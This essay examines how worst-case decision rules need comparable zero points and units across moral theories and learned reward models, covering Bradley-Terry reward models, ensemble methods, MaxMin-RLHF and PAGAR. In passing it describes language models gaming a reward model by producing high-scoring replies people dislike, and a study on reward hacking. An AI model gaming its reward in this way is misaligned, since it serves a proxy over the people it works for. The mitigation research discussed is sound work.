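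Take a utilitarian theory that adds up the years people live, and a prioritarian theory that favours people with shorter lives by adding up the square roots of their years. On both theories, giving two people of the same age nine more years each is twice as good as giving nine more years to only one of them. Both theories therefore pass the test at every age.

If the people are 16, nine more years for one of them are worth 9 units to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 unit to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

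This difference can change the choice. Suppose an agent can give nine years to the 16-year-old or twelve years to the 64-year-old. The utilitarian theory favours the older person by 3 units, and the prioritarian theory favours the younger by about 0.28. If one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units, the largest regret is 2.54 from helping the older person and 3 from helping the younger, so minimax regret selects helping the older person. If one prioritarian unit equals 16.5 utilitarian units, the largest regret from helping the older person rises to about 4.67, and minimax regret selects helping the younger.

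Tarsney suggests that theories share a unit when they recognise the same kind of reason. For example, if two theories both value beauty, a given amount of it should by default count equally in both. *Moral Uncertainty* considers three theories, the first valuing pleasure and knowledge, the second knowledge and beauty, and the third beauty and pleasure. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge in the first, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty in the second, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure in the third. If each kind of value counts equally wherever it appears, one unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure, which is a contradiction.

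Tarsney answers that the default can fail, but that the agent then needs a belief that explains why pleasure is worth more in one theory than in another. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that this requires the agent to have the comparisons whose existence the sceptic questions. Even if the proposal succeeds, it compares the strength of reasons, so it supplies units but not levels.

Average and total utilitarianism show how much can depend on the choice of common ground. In a case from Brian Hedden, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and cut average wellbeing from w to w/2. This would lower the average by w/2 and raise the total by 6 billion × w.

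Suppose the agent treats one person's enjoyment of a cup of tea as an equally large gain under both theories. If N people are alive, the tea raises the average by 1/N as much as it raises the total, so the agent must multiply utilities under average utilitarianism by N. The policy then loses N × w/2 under average utilitarianism and gains 6 billion × w under total utilitarianism.

Under minimax regret, the agent adopts the policy if N is below 12 billion and rejects it if N is above that. The agent therefore adopts it if they imagine the tea in today's world, but rejects it if they imagine the tea in the world the policy would create.

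Maximin also needs a common level across the theories. Suppose N is 6 billion and zero wellbeing marks the same level in both theories. The present world then has a utility of 6 billion × w under both, and the policy lowers this to 3 billion × w under average utilitarianism. Maximin therefore rejects the policy, although minimax regret accepts it with the same units.

### Working back from verdicts

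Ross also suggested that how an agent should act when unsure between theories determines how the theories compare. *Moral Uncertainty* reports that Stefan Riedener endorses this idea. Suppose an agent gives 10% probability to a theory that favours option A and 90% to one that favours option B, and A is still the appropriate choice. If the agent should maximise expected value, A's advantage under the first theory must be at least nine times B's advantage under the second.

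*Moral Uncertainty* objects that this reverses the order of explanation. If we think someone should donate to the poor even though they doubt they have a duty to, that is because much more is at stake if the duty is real. A constructivist could accept the reversed order and hold that comparisons between theories are just the result of careful deliberation about what to do.

The comparison we infer depends on the rule we assume. If A is the right choice by minimax regret, we can infer only that A's advantage under the first theory is at least as large as B's under the second, since the rule doesn't use probabilities. If A is the right choice by maximin, A under the second theory must be at least as good as B under the first. This is a comparison of levels, so we can't infer from it how the two advantages compare.

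The approach can therefore supply either kind of comparison only to an agent that already knows which rule to use, so it cannot help us choose between the rules.

### A scale that all theories share

*Moral Uncertainty* favours a universal scale and defends it by analogy with mass. Some philosophers think facts about mass are ultimately facts about which objects are heavier than others. Others think each object has its own intrinsic amount of mass, so a world where everything had twice the mass would be a different world. If options likewise have intrinsic amounts of value, two theories could rank every lottery the same way and still differ in how much value is at stake.

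The book's example is Sophie, who used to think her family and friends mattered more than strangers but now thinks everyone matters equally. She might have concluded that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter more. Both views lead to the same preferences between lotteries, but every gain is larger under the second.

A universal scale would supply both the unit comparisons that minimax regret needs and the level comparisons that maximin needs. If each option has an intrinsic amount of value under each theory, we can ask whether A is better under one theory than B is under another. *Moral Uncertainty* lists a question of this kind among those that should make sense, although it doesn't develop level comparisons.

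One of its examples also seems to involve levels. A man called Meursault gradually stops believing in the value of art, then of other people's interests, and finally of his own happiness. At each step he thinks the world contains less positive value. He is comparing the value of the whole world under successive theories, not just the gains from his choices.

Intrinsic amounts of value do not guarantee comparability. Nebel leans towards a similar view of value but gives each person a separate set of possible values, and treats whether these sets are the same as a further question. Each theory could also have its own set.

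Even if the scale exists, an agent still has to find out where each theory lies on it. *Moral Uncertainty* recommends spreading probability over versions of a theory that differ only in how much is at stake. This doesn't help an agent that uses a worst-case rule without probabilities. Suppose the agent in the running example includes three versions of hypothesis 2, with its utilities multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Minimax regret then picks C, as it does when the agent includes only the version multiplied by 10.

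If the agent instead averages over the possible scaling factors, its choice can depend on which hypothesis it takes as the standard. If hypothesis 1 is the standard and hypothesis 2 should be multiplied by either 0.1 or 10, with equal probability, the average factor is 5.05 and minimax regret picks C. If hypothesis 2 is the standard, the factor on hypothesis 1 is either 10 or 0.1, which also averages 5.05, and minimax regret picks A. A universal scale would avoid this problem only if the agent could assign probabilities to each theory's position on it.

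### If there is no fact to find

Sceptics deny that there is any such scale. The most general argument for this in *Moral Uncertainty* is that a theory's utilities only represent how it ranks options and lotteries, so their unit and zero are arbitrary. If this is right, moral theories alone do not determine what an agent should choose under either rule.

*Moral Uncertainty* replies that people seem to make such comparisons all the time. For example, we can say that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights than if they don't. A sceptic can answer that this describes only where killing animals ranks among other wrongs. The book responds that rank alone could not explain why a small chance that animals have rights seems a good reason not to order factory-farmed chicken. This supports comparing gains but leaves open whether levels can be compared.

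Another reply is that, even if there may be no fact about how the hypotheses compare, the agent still has to choose, so it can decide on a comparison and state it openly. In the first example of this section, it would state that it counts treating the patient as an equally large gain under all three hypotheses. Others could then see what its choice depends on and try a different assumption. A rough comparison can be enough, as it was for both rules in the original running example.

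The sceptic can point out that two agents with the same hypotheses might then choose differently without either making a mistake. Nebel raises a related worry about economists who stipulate that zero utility represents a neutral life. It is unclear how this differs from assuming that wellbeing has a richer scale, or what justifies one stipulation over another. Stating the comparison openly separates what the moral views imply from what the agent has added, but it doesn't answer either objection.

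## Do learned reward functions carry the comparisons these rules need?

Value hypotheses can come from data as well as moral philosophy. A developer can fit several reward functions to people's choices or demonstrations, then apply a worst-case rule because any of them may be wrong. Each fitted function has a definite zero and unit, but the data may not have determined either one.

### What behaviour and preferences fix

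If the data show someone behaving optimally, we can't infer the unit of their reward function, because multiplying the function by a positive number leaves the same behaviour optimal. In a task that never ends, we can't infer the zero either. If a reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now, adding c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, or 20c when γ = 0.95. Zhou and Li (2023) point out in *PAGAR* that several reward functions can fit an expert's demonstrations even when the data are infinite.

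Developers of language models usually collect comparisons instead. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model is a neural network that learns to predict these choices. Let d be the score of the first reply minus the score of the second. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the rater picks the first reply with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. We can therefore shift the zero point for each prompt separately, by adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt, without changing any prediction. This is harmless when a developer uses one reward model to rank replies to one prompt, because the constant shifts every score equally.

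Changing the unit, by contrast, changes the predictions. A score difference of 1 predicts that the rater picks the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. But the unit reflects how consistently raters choose, which depends on both how noisy their choices are and how much they value the difference. If v is the difference in value and τ is the level of noise, training recovers only v/τ.

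Suppose two groups of raters care equally about some improvement. One group is careful and picks the better reply 75% of the time, while the other is hurried and picks it 60% of the time. The fitted reward differences are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the careful group and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for the hurried group. Minimax regret would treat the loss of this improvement as 2.7 times as large for the careful group as for the hurried one.

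The noise level can be used to compare units across candidates when it is the same for every candidate. This is plausible for reward models that learn from the same raters' answers and differ only in their random seeds, because they all estimate the same quantity in the same unit. It is much less plausible for separate groups of people. Raters can also be very consistent about something they hardly care about, such as a spelling mistake.

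The noise must also have the form the model assumes. Suppose raters agree on the order of three replies, but a clerical error reverses a random quarter of the labels. Every pair then has odds of 3 to 1, which implies a score difference of 1.10. But the difference between the best and worst replies must be the sum of the two smaller steps, or 2.20, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. If there is no noise, larger score differences always fit better, and the unit depends on when training stops. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a 51% preference and a 99% preference can end up as the same label.

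### Two reward models and two replies

Suppose two reward models score two replies to the same prompt.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest score | Model 2 plus 3 | Lowest score after adding 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Reply 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Maximin picks reply 2 with the original scores. Adding 3 to both of model 2's scores makes maximin pick reply 1, although model 2 still predicts that raters choose reply 2 about 67% of the time. Minimax regret picks reply 1 before and after the change.

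Minimax regret still requires comparable units. If the raters behind model 1 had been twice as noisy, its scores would have been 1.0 and 0.5. Reply 2's largest regret would then be 0.5, below reply 1's 0.7, so minimax regret would pick reply 2.

### Worst-case rules for sets of reward models

A language model trained to maximise a reward model's score can find replies that score highly but people would not like. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) by training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and giving each reply the lowest of the five scores. A larger reward model stood in for the human raters, and in one version the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. When they used reward models trained on the mislabelled data to pick the best of up to 12,500 replies, picking by the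 average score eventually led to worse replies as the number of candidates grew, but picking by the lowest score did not.

Their formula takes the minimum of the models' outputs without correcting for the free constants. If one model's constant for a prompt were far below the others', the minimum would be that model's output. The good results suggest this rarely happened. Sharing a starting network and training data may have kept the models' constants close, but the Bradley-Terry model doesn't guarantee that they will be.

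Coste and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the variance between models from their average score. Shifting one model's scores can change this rule's choice too. With a multiple of 0.5, which worked best in their tests of picking among many replies, the two replies in the table score 0.97 and 1.10. Adding 3 to model 2's scores changes these totals to 2.47 and 1.32, so the rule picks reply 1 instead of reply 2.

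Hahami and colleagues derive the average, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula:

−β log(average of e^(−rᵢ/β)),

where rᵢ is model i's score for the reply. As β grows, the result approaches the average, and as β approaches 0 it approaches the minimum. The variance penalty is an approximation that is exact when the possible scores follow a normal distribution. Their main text has no experiments and does not discuss the free constants, but the formula makes their effect easy to see. Adding C to model i's scores multiplies its term by e^(−C/β), just as reducing its weight in the average would. With β = 1, adding 3 to model 2's scores cuts its weight to about a twentieth and moves the choice from reply 2 to reply 1. Only in the limit where the formula becomes a plain average do the constants stop affecting the choice.

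In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) warned that the minimum and the median are "meaningless" if the reward models use different additive constants. To set these constants, they added a training penalty of 0.01 times the square of the two replies' total score.

For a single pair, this works without changing the predictions, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the scores and the penalty depends only on their sum. Any positive η therefore favours a sum of 0 without affecting the difference. With several replies to the same prompt, the sums of overlapping pairs can't all be 0 unless every score is 0, so the penalty also shrinks the differences slightly.

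In the example, centring the scores gives 0.5 and −0.5 under model 1, and −0.35 and 0.35 under model 2. The lowest scores are now −0.35 for reply 1 and −0.5 for reply 2, so maximin picks reply 1. Each reply's lowest score is minus half its largest regret. Maximin on centred scores therefore agrees with minimax regret whenever there are two replies and each model's scores are centred on that pair.

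The agreement may not extend to replies that a language model generates later. The penalty sets the zero near the average of the training replies, which may be better or worse than the new ones. Using the minimum then amounts to a level comparison, because it assumes that the average training reply to each prompt is equally good according to every reward model.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared using the minimum score with using the average score from sets of five reward models, each trained from scratch with its own random seed. They picked the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies. They then used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen output beat one from the original language model.

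| Task and size of each reward model | Average of five | Minimum of five | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 72.1% | 72.7% | 68.5% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 85.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 90.0% | 88.3% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 75.2% | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 79.2% | 77.6% | 75.9% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 81.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

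Taking the minimum across reward models beat using a single reward model every time, but it beat taking the average only once. All the reward models for these two tasks used the same η, so the results don't show how much the choice of zero matters. No choice of zero or unit can correct an error that all the reward models share. For example, every reward model for the dialogue task favoured lists, so after training, about half of the language model's replies contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.

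The third task in Eisenstein and colleagues' study avoided the free constants. Its reward models learned from labels on individual examples, which recorded whether one text supported another. Such labels give information about reward levels, and the study combined these models without adjusting them. The levels are comparable only if the labels mean the same thing for every model, which would be doubtful if different groups applied different standards.

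Later papers differ in how they treat each reward function's zero point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the minimum as a baseline and describes it simply as the lowest reward in the set. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts a term for each prompt from each model's scores before taking the minimum. The term comes from replies outside that model's share of the data. The paper assumes "without loss of generality" that the true reward for each prompt averages 0 over the replies in the data. This assumption is harmless for one reward function, but applying it to several makes the average reply equally good under all of them.

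### Groups with different preferences

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, a method for training a language model to serve groups with different preferences. As *MPO* (2025) describes it, the method learns a separate reward model for each group and maximises the lowest expected reward. *Projection Optimization* (2025) relates its framework to this objective. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calls MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness between groups, and tries to improve the reward estimates for minorities by learning traits that the groups share.

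The assumption of a common scale is much harder to justify here. If models 1 and 2 in the example represent two groups, adding 3 to the second group's scores changes which group counts as worse off, although nobody's preferences have changed. The groups may also differ in how consistently they choose, so even their gains may not be comparable. Better estimates of each group's preferences would not remove either problem, because the constants would remain undetermined even with unlimited data. Max-min training therefore needs an explicit convention for each group's zero and unit, and this choice partly determines which group the method helps.

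Developers of image generators have run into the problem of units. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a reward learned from preferences with a checklist that scores each requirement as 0 or 1. If their scales differ widely, the reward with the highest variance dominates the sum, so the method normalises each reward over the images generated for the same prompt before adding the rewards together. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise subtracts each reward's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation plus a small constant.

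These methods add the rewards, so the subtraction can't affect which image scores highest for a prompt, but the division can. Under maximin, both could affect the choice. When there are only two replies and two reward models disagree about which is better, standardising leads to the same tie as dividing by the range (ignoring the small constant).

### Uncertain rewards in decision processes

Minimax regret has a longer history in planning problems with many steps. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) start with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state. They minimise the largest regret over all reward functions within the bounds, and narrow the bounds by asking the user whether a particular reward is at least a given number. The user can answer by comparing an outcome with a lottery, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern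 method. The bounds and answers all use one scale, so the candidate reward functions share a zero and a unit.

In 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, their best procedure found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. In a computing problem with 900 combinations of state and action, its questions covered 12% of the combinations, compared with more than 68% for the corresponding maximin procedure.

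Part of the reason is that maximin ignores the upper bounds. When each reward has its own bounds, the worst case for any policy sets every reward to its lower bound, so maximin finds the best policy for those lower bounds. Minimax regret also depends on how good the alternatives could be. Both procedures used the same scale, so minimax regret's advantage here comes from the rule itself.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, speed up the calculation and also assume a bounded set of reward functions. The bound is essential because multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies a policy's regret by the same number. If every positive multiple of a candidate were also a candidate, any policy with some regret would have unlimited maximum regret.

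Zhou and Li take their candidates from an expert's demonstrations instead. Their method, PAGAR, uses the set of reward functions under which the expert does well, and searches for a policy that minimizes the largest regret over this set. In one version, a reward function is included if the expert's regret under it is at most some limit L.

This test depends on the unit. If L is 1, a reward function under which the expert has a regret of 5 fails, but the same function multiplied by 0.1 passes. Suppose the set includes every multiple that passes. The largest multiple that passes gives the expert a regret of exactly L, so the other policy's regret under it is

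L × (regret of the policy) / (regret of the expert).

The unit cancels, and regret is measured relative to the expert's regret. But if the expert is optimal under some reward function, every positive multiple of that function is also allowed, so the regret of any policy that is suboptimal under it can be arbitrarily large. The method therefore still needs a bound on the size of the rewards.

Another version of PAGAR adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's behaviour. The bonus does not change when the reward function is rescaled, so it fixes a unit for the rewards, much as the assumed noise does in the Bradley-Terry model. The practical algorithm also limits the scale by penalising the largest absolute reward.

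In an example from *PAGAR*, the agent's success depends on the unit of reward. The task is to visit each of two states with a probability of at least 1/2 within five steps. To succeed, the agent must take a certain first action with a probability between 1/2 and 125/178 (about 0.70). Each candidate reward function is a weighted average of two features, each worth 1 in its own state. The reward function that best fits the demonstrations counts only one feature, so its optimal policy always takes the action and fails the task. Minimax regret succeeds if the set of candidates is large enough.

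Let g₁ be the gain from taking the action when only the first feature counts, and g₂ the gain from not taking it when only the second counts. If both cases are in the set, the largest regret is smallest when

(1 − p)g₁ = pg₂, or p/(1 − p) = g₁/g₂.

The policy succeeds only if this ratio is between 1 and about 2.36. If we made the second feature worth 3 instead of 1, the ratio would fall to a third, at most 0.79, and the policy would fail even though neither the task nor the demonstrations had changed.

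Zhou and Li's guarantees also depend on comparing units across reward functions. One of their conditions is that the largest spread in utility among successful policies, under any reward function in the set that suits the task, is smaller than the smallest gap between success and failure under any such function. If the spread is 1 and the gap is 3 under each of two functions, the condition holds. Multiplying one function by 4 raises its spread to 4, which is more than the other's gap of 3, so the guarantee no longer applies.

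*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) extends the method to tasks without a simple pass or fail, and keeps the same measure of regret. One of its experiments, set in a maze with a locked door, comes close to testing normalisation. It compares two versions of the reward network, one whose outputs for the actions in each state must sum to 1 and one without this restriction. PAGAR needed fewer samples than the standard method with either version. But the restriction also changes which reward functions the network can represent, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the zero or the unit.

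### Measuring from a reference policy

Another approach sets each function's zero at what would happen anyway. One proposal for a cautious AI system applies maximin to a set of utility functions, each shifted so that shutting down immediately has an expected utility of 0. Like any zero set at the status quo, this prevents the system from picking a policy that is worse than the default under even one function in the set. If the set contains a function and its negative, no policy can be positive under both, so the system can do no better than shut down.

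This guarantee holds under rescaling, but rescaling can still change which safe policy is chosen. The zero point also depends on predicting what people would do if the system shut down, which may be hard.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) fixes both the zero and the unit in a similar way. A developer has an imperfect proxy for the true reward and a reference policy whose behaviour is known. The candidates are all reward functions with a given correlation to the proxy under the reference policy. The method maximises the lowest expected reward over this set.

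Liu and colleagues give every candidate the same mean M and standard deviation V under the reference policy. They show that a policy's worst-case reward is then M + Vw, where w depends only on the policy, so the values of M and V do not affect which policy is best. The best policy would also stay the same if every candidate could have any standard deviation between the same two positive limits. But it could change if particular candidates had their own means or standard deviations. The method therefore assumes that the reference policy is equally good, and the stakes equally large, under every candidate. The assumption about stakes is the equal-variance rule that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose for moral theories.

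Liu and colleagues test the method in five environments, including traffic control, pandemic response and language-model training. The method achieves higher worst-case rewards than an earlier one that penalises departures from the reference policy. In the main experiments they vary the correlation but keep M at 0 and V at 1. They also measure worst-case rewards under this normalisation, so their comparison between methods depends on it.

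No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test how these conventions affect a worst-case rule by changing only a zero point or a unit while keeping the candidates and the rule the same. For sets of reward models, a first test would not require retraining. A researcher could add a constant to one model's scores, using a different constant for each prompt, and check whether maximin then selects worse replies. The added constants would not change that model's predictions of people's preferences.
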